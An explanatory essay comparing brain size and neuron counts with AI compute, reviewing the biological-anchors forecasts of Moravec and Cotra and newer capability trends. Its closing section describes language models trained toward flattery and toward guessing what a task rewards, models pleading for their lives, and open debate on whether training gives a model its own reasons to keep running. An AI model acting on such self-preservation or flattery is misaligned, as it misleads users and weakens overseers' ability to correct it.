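But a twofold difference in neuron density doesn't explain why ravens score about as well as chimpanzees. If a chimpanzee's brain has 25 times the volume of a raven's and half the density of neurons, the chimpanzee still has about 12 times as many neurons. The difference is smaller if we count only neurons in the forebrain. We would still need another adjustment to make the counts equal, and we would be choosing it because we already knew how the animals had scored.

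Whether an elephant has more neurons than a human depends on which neurons we count. Its brain has three times as many in total, but 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum. The elephant's cerebellum has 45 neurons for each one in the cerebral cortex, compared with about four in most other mammals that Herculano-Houzel's group had studied. The researchers suspect that the extra neurons help control the trunk or process the very low sounds elephants use to communicate. The elephant's cortex weighs twice as much as ours but has only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with 16.3 billion in a human's.

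Herculano-Houzel and colleagues conclude that humans' greater cognitive abilities are associated with the number of neurons in the cortex, rather than in the whole brain. This may well be right. But they had earlier proposed that the best guide was the total for the cortex and cerebellum together, and the elephant they examined has three times as many of those neurons as a human. They narrowed the count after the broader one implausibly ranked the elephant above humans. We couldn't make the same correction for a language model, because we don't know which parameters would correspond to a cortex.

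### What insects do with few neurons

A fairy wasp is no longer than the width of three human hairs side by side, and its brain has fewer than 10,000 neurons. The wasp can still walk, fly, mate, find a host and lay its eggs. Bees can learn to recognise particular human faces and to tell Monet's paintings from Picasso's, usually from fewer than ten examples.

Chittka and Niven (2009), in *Are bigger brains better?*, argue from cases like these that brain size has less to do with cognitive ability than people assume. They cite analyses of neural networks in which something like counting, attention or sorting into categories needs very few neurons. They suggest that large animals have large brains partly because they need larger neurons for purely physical reasons. Larger brains also repeat the same circuits many times, which makes the senses more precise and allows more parallel processing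 and memory storage. They doubt that any of this produces new kinds of behaviour, and suspect that the way circuits connect matters more.

This argument is stronger against the idea that a new ability appears at some particular brain size than against the idea that size matters at all. A larger brain can provide finer perception and more memory, and with enough of both an animal may succeed at tasks where a smaller-brained relative fails. The argument also relies on what a circuit could do in principle. A small network that can distinguish two quantities doesn't have to do anything else, while a bee must fit that circuit into a brain that also controls flight and navigation.

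A larger brain region sometimes improves only one ability. *Heliconius* butterflies have unusually large mushroom bodies, the learning and memory regions that the bee proposal counts. The butterflies feed on pollen and have to remember routes between distant plants. Leadbeater and Thornton report that *Heliconius* have better long-term visual memory than related butterflies but are no better at learning about smells. The mushroom bodies process sights and smells in different circuits, so the growth of one circuit need not improve the other. Someone who knew only the region's size would probably have predicted an improvement in both abilities.

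A small neuron count can also reflect a task the animal doesn't face. Ants tend to have fewer neurons than bees and wasps. The researchers who counted them think this is because most ants don't fly and so need less brain for vision and flight control. If they are right, we may learn little from a bee's extra neurons about whether it is better than an ant at anything else. The same problem arises when we compare either insect with a language model, which doesn't have to control flight.

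### What Sutskever's slide measures

In December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever showed a graph of brain mass against body mass at NeurIPS, an AI research conference. Most of the animals fall near one straight line, but the hominids, including *Homo habilis*, Neanderthals and modern humans, follow a steeper one. Sutskever suggested that nature has more than one scaling law and that researchers have so far found only the first one for AI.

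Both axes of the graph are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the mass by a fixed amount. A straight line then means that

brain mass = *a* × (body mass)^*k*

where *a* is a constant and *k* is the slope. Suppose that *k* is 0.75. An animal with ten times the body mass then has a brain about 5.6 times as heavy. If *k* were 1.5, the brain would be about 32 times as heavy. These values are only for illustration, but they show what a steeper slope means: brain mass rises faster as body mass rises.

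Neither axis of Sutskever's graph measures ability or computing power. In AI, a scaling law normally relates a model's performance to the compute, data or parameters that went into it, so a steeper line would mean that extra resources produce a larger improvement. The horizontal axis of Sutskever's graph shows the animal's body weight, which a language model doesn't have.

Brain mass also isn't a reliable measure of computing power. The neurons in an elephant's cortex are on average 10 to 40 times as large as those of other mammals, so a gram of elephant cortex contains far fewer neurons.

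An animal's distance from the main line may be an indirect measure of its intelligence. This distance is called the encephalization quotient (EQ), which is the animal's actual brain mass divided by the mass expected for its body. The measure became popular because humans have by far the highest EQ, at 7 to 8, but it works much less well for ranking other animals. An African elephant has an EQ of 1.3, similar to that of a camel or a squirrel, which doesn't fit how elephants behave. Capuchin monkeys have a higher EQ than great apes, although the apes are more flexible and capable. In MacLean's test, brain volume adjusted for body size was also the worse predictor.

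Sutskever could reply that he was offering a precedent, not a measurement. It is reasonable to argue that because a long-standing relationship changed in the hominids, one in AI might change too. But we can't tell from the graph whether hominids got more ability out of each neuron or simply had more neurons. If Herculano-Houzel and colleagues are right that what distinguishes us is the number of neurons in our cortex, then the hominid line gained ability through a bigger network, which is a method AI developers already know.

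### A bee and a vision model on a similar task

To test whether equal computing power brings equal ability, we need an animal and a machine that do roughly the same thing. Cotra's forecasting report had suggested that computer vision models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks while using a similar amount of compute. Eleni Shor, the Open Philanthropy intern who posts as guicost, checked this on few-shot image classification, in which the learner sees only a few labelled examples of each category and must then classify new pictures.

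The data on bees come from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in 2004. They used a maze with three chambers:

1. A bee enters the first chamber and sees a sample picture on the wall in front of it.
2. It flies through a hole in that wall into the second chamber. Through a transparent wall it can see four pictures at the back of the third chamber, each with a tube beside it.
3. It flies into the third chamber and lands on a tube. Only the tube beside the matching picture leads to sugar solution.

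The researchers trained the bees for three days, and each bee earned about 80 rewards. During training, the correct picture was identical to the sample. In the hardest test, the correct picture was a new one from the same category as the sample (star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems or landscapes). The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers kept moving the correct picture so that the bees couldn't memorise its position, and ran a control to rule out smell.

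The bees did no better when the correct picture was identical to the sample, which suggests that their difficulty was not in learning the categories. Shor thinks the pictures were hard to see. Shor estimates from the layout of the maze and the resolution of a bee's eye that each picture appeared to the bee as about 20 by 20 pixels.

To compare with the bees, Shor chose a model by Lee and colleagues (2019) that classifies small pictures after seeing one example of each category. It was the least accurate of the models listed for its benchmark, so its accuracy was closest to that of the bees.

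| | Bees | Vision model |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 4 | 5 |
| Picture size in pixels | about 20 × 20 | 32 × 32 |
| Correct answers | about 60% | 72.8% |
| FLOP per picture | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁷ |

Choosing among five options is harder than choosing among four, and Shor estimates that the bees would have scored about 55% with five. The model therefore did clearly better, though two of the bees' four categories were flowers that look very similar.

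Shor estimated the model's computation by taking the known computation of a similar, larger network and scaling it down for the number of layers and the size of the picture. For the bee, Shor started from Carlsmith's method, assigned about a third of the brain's computing power, or 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, to the task, and assumed that the bee takes five seconds to decide, which gives 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. On these estimates, the bee uses 1,000 times as much computation as the model.

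Shor calls the five seconds somewhat arbitrary. If a bee needs only one second, the ratio drops to 200. The model's figure doesn't depend on time, because the model performs the same operations for each picture whether the computer is fast or slow.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, replying to the post, thought the comparison favoured the model for three reasons:

- Bees use their eyesight for much else, such as judging distance and detecting movement. The model only needs features that help it classify.
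- Even as classifiers, bees are probably more general. Shah suspected that the model would do badly on very different pictures, such as stylised ones. Shor thought this plausible, since bees can classify abstract shapes.
- A bee may recognise the right picture and still fly elsewhere. It might know the answer 90% of the time but go to the correct tube only 60% of the time.

Shah considered what the result implies for an AI system with a very broad effect on the world. Such a system would need to be fairly general, so its advantage over a human brain should be smaller than a specialised classifier's advantage over a bee. He guessed that it would be about 50 times smaller, which means the system would need about 20 times less compute than a human brain, instead of 1,000 times less. He called the number a wild guess, and it is hard to see how anyone could do much better from one experiment.

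Another reader pointed out an adjustment in the opposite direction: engineers can often cut the computation in networks like this one by a factor of ten or more with little loss of accuracy, for example by storing numbers less precisely. Using a trimmed model would raise the original ratio to about 10,000. Engineers can't trim a bee's brain in the same way, but if this task were the only one a bee had to perform, evolution might have found a way to do it with much less computation.

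The choice of task affects the ratio far more than any of these corrections, so no single ratio converts computing power into ability. Shor notes that a person adding two numbers uses a few quadrillion times as much computation as a desktop computer does. That ratio is useless for forecasting, because human brains did not evolve to do arithmetic. Picture classification is a fairer test, but it is only one task, and the model can't look for flowers or fly home.

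Bees are also more sample-efficient than the model, meaning that they need fewer examples to reach a given level of performance. Zhang and colleagues trained their bees only to find an identical picture, but the bees then matched pictures by category without being trained to. The model was first trained on many few-shot classification problems. Shor estimates that bees need orders of magnitude fewer such problems.

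Shor gives two reasons to be cautious about this advantage. Evolution may have given bees useful knowledge of what natural things look like, whereas researchers know exactly what the model has seen. Bees also received sugar for correct choices during the tests, and each made about 28 visits in the category test, so they may have learned while being tested. Zhang and colleagues limited this by testing each bee for only two visits at a time, with the original training in between. Neither reason seems enough to explain the whole difference, but the first is hard to rule out with any animal.

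### From a wiring diagram to a behaving animal

Like its size, a complete map of a nervous system's connections is only a partial guide to what it can do. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* long ago. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another or how slower chemical signals change the circuit over time. Modellers have to estimate these things or adjust them until the simulation behaves plausibly.

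BAAIWorm, a simulation that researchers in Beijing published in 2024, models 136 of the worm's neurons and connects them to a simulated body with muscles. The researchers adjusted the strengths of the connections so that activity in the model resembled recordings from real worms. The simulated worm wriggles towards food along a zigzag path, much as a real one does. The simulation doesn't include the worm's other behaviours, such as mating, laying eggs or learning which smells go with food.

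The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons. In 2024 the international FlyWire project published a map of an adult fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a simulation in which each neuron simply adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons take part when a fly extends its mouthparts to feed.

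The wiring alone therefore predicts some behaviour, which a neuron count could never do. But Shiu's simulation had no body, and its synapses did not change with experience. In 2025, Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues took the opposite approach, simulating the physics of a fly's body in detail without using a fly's wiring. They trained an artificial network to control the body by imitating the recorded movements of real flies, and the simulated fly can walk and fly like a real one.

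Joining a realistic brain to a realistic body is harder than building either, because the brain has to respond to what the body senses from moment to moment. In the early 2020s, a reader of Shor's post reported that Logan Thrasher Collins, who had argued for emulating insect brains, thought a nearly accurate fly brain might be possible in about 20 years. Even a real fly, with all its neurons connected correctly, behaves differently depending on whether it is hungry and what it has learned.

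## How have forecasts based on brain size turned out?

Hans Moravec and Ajeya Cotra both used the human brain to predict when machines would match people, and much of what they predicted can now be checked. Moravec was right about when the hardware would be available, but the robots he predicted did not arrive on time. Cotra's date now looks about twenty years too late, mostly because of an estimate unrelated to brains.

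### Moravec's robots

In 1998 Moravec predicted that a computer as powerful as a human brain, which he put at 100 million MIPS, would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. He extended the trend in computing power per dollar. Computer capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. A 1999 Apple laptop ran at about 500 MIPS, so reaching 100 million takes between 17 and 18 doublings. At 18 months per doubling, that would happen in 2025.

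Moravec's hardware forecast was very close. In January 2025 Nvidia began selling the RTX 5090, a graphics card that performs about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second, for $1,999. That is 100 million MIPS if we count each operation as one instruction, and the price is roughly $1,000 in 1998 dollars. A graphics card reaches this speed only when it performs the same operation on many numbers at once, while Moravec was rating general-purpose computers. But neural networks require this kind of arithmetic, so the forecast was right for the purpose he had in mind.

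It doesn't follow that 100 million MIPS is the right figure for a brain, and Carlsmith's best guess is ten times higher.

In 1999 Moravec also described a series of robots, each with the computing power of some animal. In the table below, "hardware" shows whether computers of the stated power are cheap enough to put in a robot, and "behaviour" shows whether anyone sells a robot that does what he described.

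| Robot | MIPS | Due | Hardware | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guppy: finds its way reliably through unfamiliar buildings | 1,000 | before 2010 | Met | Unclear |
| Lizard: does almost any simple chore | 5,000 | 2010 | Met | Missed |
| Mouse: improves through reward and punishment | 100,000 | between 2010 and 2040 | Met | Unclear |
| Monkey: learns by rehearsing in a simulated world | 5 million | between 2010 and 2040 | Met | Unclear |
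| Human: reasons and generalises | 100 million | hardware in the 2020s, robot by 2040 | Met | Not yet due |

The clearest miss is Moravec's forecast for robots with computing power comparable to a lizard's brain, which he put at 5,000 MIPS. He expected that by 2010 robots as big as people would be able to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Ordinary desktop computers had passed 5,000 MIPS several years earlier, but nobody was selling such a robot. He was more accurate about small robot vacuum cleaners, which he expected to come first. iRobot launched the Roomba in 2002, although its models only began to map the home in 2015.

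Moravec's forecasts of mouse-level and monkey-level robots are harder to judge because the methods exist but the robots don't. Researchers now routinely train robots by reinforcement learning in simulation, but Moravec imagined a household robot that would train itself this way and get steadily better at its chores. He also thought a monkey-level robot could explain that it had put candles on the table because its owner likes candlelit dinners. Language models can easily give such an explanation, but they can't carry out the physical task.

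Moravec expected abstract reasoning to come last, once engineers had added powerful reasoning programs to a robot that could already do housework. In practice, AI systems could write computer programs before any robot could reliably tidy a kitchen. A metaphor in his 1998 article is a better guide to the order. He pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers slowly flood, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and walking, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks. This implies that chores should be among the last things computers master. The animal scale suggested the opposite, because lizards can move about but can't prove theorems.

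To his credit, Moravec said what evidence would count against his view. If computing power were not enough, he wrote, robots would still lack some skills even after their computers had enough power to match the whole brain. Their failure to take out the garbage in 2010 seems to be such a case, at least for the comparison with a lizard's brain. It doesn't prove that brains have some secret ingredient, because those robots also lacked anything like a lizard's evolution or experience. Moravec expected manufacturers to train their programs on machines with perhaps 1,000 times the power of the robot's own computer, but he didn't estimate how much training a lizard-like robot would need.

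Leaving out the computation needed for training is a large omission. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, which would have taken nearly three years on a computer 1,000 times as fast as one just fast enough to run the model at ten tokens per second.

### Cotra's calculation

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made training the centre of the forecast. TAI stands for transformative AI, which means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method works like this:

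1. Choose several biological anchors.
2. Convert each anchor into the training compute that a transformative model would need with the algorithms of 2020.
3. Give each anchor a weight and combine them into one probability distribution.
4. Project how much compute developers will be able to afford each year, and how far better algorithms will reduce the amount they need. Together these give the growth in effective compute.
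5. For each year, read off the probability that developers can afford enough. The median forecast is the year in which this passes 50%.

Most of the work is in the second step. For anchors that assume an ordinary neural network, Cotra uses this formula:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the number of operations the model performs in the time it takes to do one second's worth of human thinking. Cotra's central value is 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain.
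- H is the "effective horizon length". Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains it as the amount of data it takes to determine whether a change to the system makes its performance better or worse. For predicting the next word, this might be a second. For running a company, it might be years.
- P is the number of parameters. Cotra's central value is 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than her figure for the brain's synapses.
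- K × P^α is the number of training examples, where K is a constant and α is about 0.8. A model with ten times the parameters therefore needs about six times as many examples.

If H is about nine hours, or 32,000 seconds, Cotra's median is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which implies about 10¹⁴ training examples (10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10³⁴). Brain size affects this estimate twice, because a more powerful model uses more compute per example and also tends to have more parameters, so it needs more examples. Cotra notes that making the model ten times as powerful multiplies the training compute by about 100.

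These are her six anchors:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles what a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁷, then 10²⁸ after an adjustment | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, H of about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, H of several years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, H of about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
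| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, H of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training resembles what all animal brains did since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | | 10% |

Even the most biological-looking anchors involve a good deal of judgement. A human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in 32 years, but Cotra sets the lifetime anchor 1,000 times higher. One reason is that AI systems already needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, had trained for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. She then raised the median again, because if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have built transformative AI already. Training AlphaStar had taken about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million.

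Cotra's evolution anchor is about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She multiplies about 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by 10²⁵ FLOP/s for all the animals alive at a typical moment, a rate based on 10²¹ nematodes (tiny worms) at 10,000 FLOP/s each. Alexander's 2026 review, discussed below, gives 10⁴⁵ FLOP instead, and mentions five anchors where Cotra's report has six. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, also take her figure to be 10⁴¹. They checked it by converting the energy the Earth receives from the Sun into computation at the efficiency of a human brain or body, and got upper limits of 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP respectively.

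For the fourth step, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the required compute every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. She capped the total improvement at a factor of 100 for the lowest anchors and 100,000 for the evolution anchor.

Cotra (2022) recalls in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* that the result was a median of about 2050 and a probability of about 15% by 2036. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) gives a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100 in *Biological Anchors*. Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, when she first posted the report, that the quantitative estimates were "very much in flux".

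### What the bees did to the date

Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times as much computing power as a brain. Shor's comparison of bees with a vision model, described in the previous section, suggested that a machine might need 1,000 times less. According to a summary of Shor's *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, changing only this ratio in Cotra's model moves the median forecast from 2050 to 2035. Shor recommended moving it only to about 2045, because the result was so uncertain.

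Even the larger shift in the forecast, 15 years, is small relative to the change in computing power that produces it. Going from ten times more to 1,000 times less is a 10,000-fold reduction, which by Cotra's rule cuts the training compute for a brain-sized network by a factor of about 100 million.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that we can infer almost nothing about what a computer needs from what a brain consumes. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive as soon as we can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks it makes no more sense to expect AGI once a computer can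 perform as many operations as a brain.

Cotra allows for a difference in efficiency between brains and machines by including a conversion factor with a wide range. Yudkowsky argues that we can't choose that range sensibly without knowing how the future system will work, and that someone who knew that wouldn't need the comparison with brains. Shor's work gives him some support, since the ratio between brain and machine depended heavily on the task.

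Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the old calculation irrelevant. He thought that if existing methods could produce AGI only in the 2050s, people would probably discover something better before then. So he expected AGI early, whether existing methods worked sooner than Cotra thought or new ones replaced them. He gave few numbers, although Alexander mentions an even-odds bet on 2030 that Yudkowsky made, not entirely seriously, with the economist Bryan Caplan.

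Karnofsky made a more modest case for the model in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, and accepted most of the specific weaknesses that critics had pointed out to him. It is reasonable to look to the brain for an upper limit. If evolution produced human intelligence with some amount of computation, a similar amount ought to be enough for us, at least if we can search as well as evolution did. The lower limit has done less well. Alexander's later review notes that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

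### What went wrong with the growth rate

In February 2026, Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared the model with six years of events. He relies on work by John Crox, who in 2025 checked Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of the model against data from the research group Epoch AI. The revision accounted for AI systems speeding up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

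| Growth per year | Expected | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute for the largest training runs | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Alexander gives all of these numbers except 2.8, which is 3.6 divided by 1.3. The number 3.6 appears twice by coincidence. Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, even though today's data centres would have sounded extravagant in 2020. They didn't account for companies also training each model for longer, but about three quarters of the error, on a logarithmic scale, comes from algorithms.

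Cotra based her figure for algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown (2020), which measured how much compute image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months and efficiency had grown nearly 1.7-fold per year. Cotra chose a slower rate because she reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet train a transformative model and see what improved it.

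Her adjustment accounts for only about a third of the error in forecasting algorithmic progress, since even 1.7-fold is well short of 3.0-fold. Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task. Later research found that the rate of progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, while improving the best AI systems is a hard one.

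Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist quoted this at the time and complained that she had focused on the wrong things. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who had two more years of data, also expected faster progress. He thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for such uncertain rates. A range of values would have made an early date look less unlikely.

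When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's version of the model, in which AI speeds up its own development, the date became 2030. Cotra's original would have given a slightly different date. Alexander still concludes that correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought her forecast very close to current expectations.

### How much did the anchors matter?

The table shows when effective compute would reach each of Cotra's anchors, and so how much the forecast date depends on the choice of anchor. It starts from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and assumes that growth stays constant.

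| Anchor | At 3.6-fold growth per year | At 10.7-fold growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, 10²⁸ FLOP | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short horizon, 10³¹ | 2034 | 2027 |
| Genome, 3 × 10³³ | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon, 3 × 10³⁴ | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon, 10³⁸ | 2046 | 2034 |
| Evolution, 10⁴¹ | 2051 | 2037 |

Most of the dates are earlier than Cotra's median because she assumed growth would slow down, for instance by capping the gains from algorithms. The later dates in the right-hand column are also too early, since companies can't keep raising their spending at this rate until 2037. But the table shows why using the wrong growth rate made the forecasts so inaccurate. A thousandfold error in the anchor moves the date by about five years at the slower rate and three at the faster one, while getting the growth rate wrong moves the date for the medium-horizon anchor by nine years.

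This partly vindicates Nostalgebraist, who argued that the model mostly amounted to assuming that computing would keep getting cheaper. If growth continues for long enough, developers will pass any anchor. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions and that the model was still useful for calculating when the growth would be enough.

Critics of Alexander's review replied that extending trends in spending or chip prices is the easy part. Cotra used biology to estimate the compute that human-level AI needs, and they think she got this badly wrong. Alexander argues that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so using only the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. But averaging helps only when the errors are independent. Four of the six anchors use the same 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the model, and if that number is wrong,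 all four are wrong in the same direction.

It is too early to say how wrong the anchors were, although their critics assume we already know. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, the largest training runs of mid-2026 would have had about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is well above the lifetime anchor and about a twentieth of the short-horizon one. If transformative AI arrives in the next year or so, the short-horizon anchor will have been about right, and the medium-horizon anchor, which Cotra weighted most heavily, will have been more than a thousand times too high. If it arrives in the early 2030s, the medium-horizon anchor will look good.

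It is also unclear whether Yudkowsky was right about the last part of his argument, that a new method would overturn the old calculation. Alexander thinks none has. But from 2024, developers got large gains by letting a model work longer on each question, and some critics think this is exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, because Cotra's model counts only training. Alexander thinks the change is too small to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude. One reason to agree with him is that letting a model work longer eventually costs more than hiring a person, which limits how far developers can take it.

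Brain size gave Cotra a reason to think the required compute was finite and might be within reach this century, at a time when GPT-3 was the best language model anyone had seen. It also directed attention to compute, and AI systems improved enormously as developers used more of it. But Cotra couldn't use brain size to predict how fast algorithms would improve, and it misled Moravec about which abilities would come first.

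### Forecasting from what AI systems can do

Forecasters can now extend a trend in measured performance instead of brain size. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long those people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Since 2024 the time horizon had doubled every 89 days.

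Following the trend in the largest models' capabilities avoids converting neurons into operations. It also accounts for the effects of better algorithms, longer training and more time spent on each question, without a separate estimate for each. If the models get more capable for a reason nobody thought of, the trend will still show it.

The choice of trend still matters. For a model's time horizon to grow from 16 hours to a working month, or about 167 hours, it has to double 3.4 times. That would take ten months at 89 days per doubling, but almost two years at 196 days, the average METR found over the whole period since 2019.

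The best models have also become too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least that level. METR had already reduced the values for recent models by up to 20% after correcting its calculation (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, March 2026). A model that succeeds half the time on well-defined software tasks may also do much worse on messy work whose results are hard to check.

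Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single score, so it doesn't depend on one set of tasks. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in 2023 (Epoch AI, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, undated), and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026 (Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026). The index shows that progress has been fast and fairly steady, but a score of 167 has no obvious meaning outside the index. The tests can also be faulty. Epoch AI corrected a well-known set of mathematics problems after finding errors in 42% of them (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, June 2026).

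Anyone who extends METR's trend must still decide what time horizon would make an AI system transformative, just as Cotra had to decide how much compute would. Alexander cites a guess by the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, that AI could begin seriously improving itself at a time horizon of a few weeks to a few months. He adds that that horizon might correspond to quite a different number on METR's graph.

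Alexander also uses METR's results to choose between Cotra's anchors. AI systems can already do most tasks that take a person seconds, and they aren't yet AGI, so he rules out the anchor with a horizon of seconds. But Cotra's horizon is how much experience it takes, during training, to tell whether a change has helped, while METR's is how long a task the finished model can do. Cotra considered that a model might learn mostly by predicting what comes next, which has a horizon of seconds, and then apply what it had learned to much longer tasks.

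Something like this seems to have happened. Developers still train language models on next-word prediction, followed by reinforcement learning on longer tasks, and these models can do work that takes a person hours. If anything, METR's results support giving the short-horizon anchor more weight than Cotra did.

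## How do training and evolution shape behaviour differently?

Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors estimate how much computation it took to produce a human mind, but not what that computation selected for. Evolution favoured animals that survived and bred, whereas developers adjust a language model until it predicts text well and earns high scores. In two essays from late 2025, Karpathy argues that this is the most important difference between animals and language models. He calls it a difference in optimisation pressure, meaning whatever selects for some behaviours over others.

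### Two lists of pressures

In *The space of minds*, Karpathy lists the pressures on each kind of system and the behaviour he expects from them. Side by side, they look roughly like this:

| | Animals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Pressures | Survival and reproduction in a dangerous physical world | Imitation of human text |
| | Life in groups, with allies and enemies | Rewards for solving set problems |
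| | Many different tasks, any of which can be fatal | Approval and continued use by the public |
| Expected behaviour | Self-preservation; drives for power and status; fear, anger and disgust; close attention to other minds; curiosity and play | Imitation of almost any writer; guessing what a task rewards; flattery; uneven ability |

A model first learns to imitate text, which supplies most of its training signal. A model that can continue any text can write like a lawyer or a villain, and Karpathy regards everything else as added to this ability. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for solving problems. In December 2025, Karpathy described rewarding answers that can be checked automatically, such as the solution to a mathematics puzzle, as that year's major new stage of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). User approval also affects models through A/B tests, in which a company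 gives two versions of a model to different groups and keeps the version they use more.

If flattering answers get better ratings, training makes them more probable. Karpathy writes that a model "deeply craves" an upvote, but his argument holds whether or not the model wants anything.

Karpathy doesn't mention size, but his argument applies to it too. A model that has only had its initial training may follow a question with five more, as in an exam paper, while the assistant that developers make from it answers the question. Both have the same number of parameters, so size can't explain the difference.

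The two columns are linked, because the people who wrote the text that models imitate have the drives in the animal column. A model can therefore plead convincingly for its life even though evolution gave it no fear of death. Researchers disagree about whether training could also give a model its own reasons to keep running.

### Is training more like evolution or a lifetime?

Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, likens pretraining, a model's initial training on text, to evolution. His example is a newborn zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. The zebra can't have learned this by trial and error, because twitching its muscles at random wouldn't teach it to run so soon. Evolution must have set up its brain in advance. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they use Internet documents to give a network a comparable head start. Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy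 evolution", and on this view the reinforcement learning that follows corresponds to what an animal learns after birth.

In *AGI is still a decade away*, Dwarkesh Patel raised an objection with Karpathy. He argued that a zebra's DNA is far too small to list every connection in its brain, so evolution seems to provide an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, while pretraining provides the knowledge itself. Karpathy partly agreed, but said that pretraining both stores facts and builds circuits that can solve problems and learn from examples. He would like to remove much of the stored knowledge and keep the circuits, because he thinks models rely on that knowledge too much.

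In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope prefers to compare training with learning during a lifetime rather than with evolution. The animals of one generation go through billions of learning steps between them, but most of what they learn is lost when they die, and the next generation inherits only their genes. Training, by contrast, changes the network's connections at every step and keeps the changes, much as experience changes a brain. Pope was arguing against people who expect AI abilities to surge because human abilities did so on an evolutionary timescale.

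Models also learn from prompts. A model can often do an unfamiliar task after seeing a few examples in the prompt, although its parameters stay the same. Patel suggested that this resembles an animal's learning more closely than pretraining does. Pretraining creates the ability to learn from a prompt, as evolution created the ability to learn from experience. Karpathy mostly agreed, but added that learning from a prompt and pretraining may be more alike than they look. In one experiment he recalled, researchers gave a network pairs of numbers that lay on a line and had it predict the next one. Inside the network they found something analogous to gradient descent, the step-by-step reduction of error that developers use in training.

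Patel also compared how much a model stores per token in training and in a prompt. Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves 0.07 bits of storage in the parameters for each token. When the model processes a prompt, it stores about 320 kilobytes of working data per token, or 35 million times as much. This fits the common experience that models answer better about a chapter in the prompt than about one in their training data. But the ratio measures memory use, not learning. Identifying one token in Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes only 17 bits, so most of the 320 kilobytes must come from calculations with parameters learned in training.

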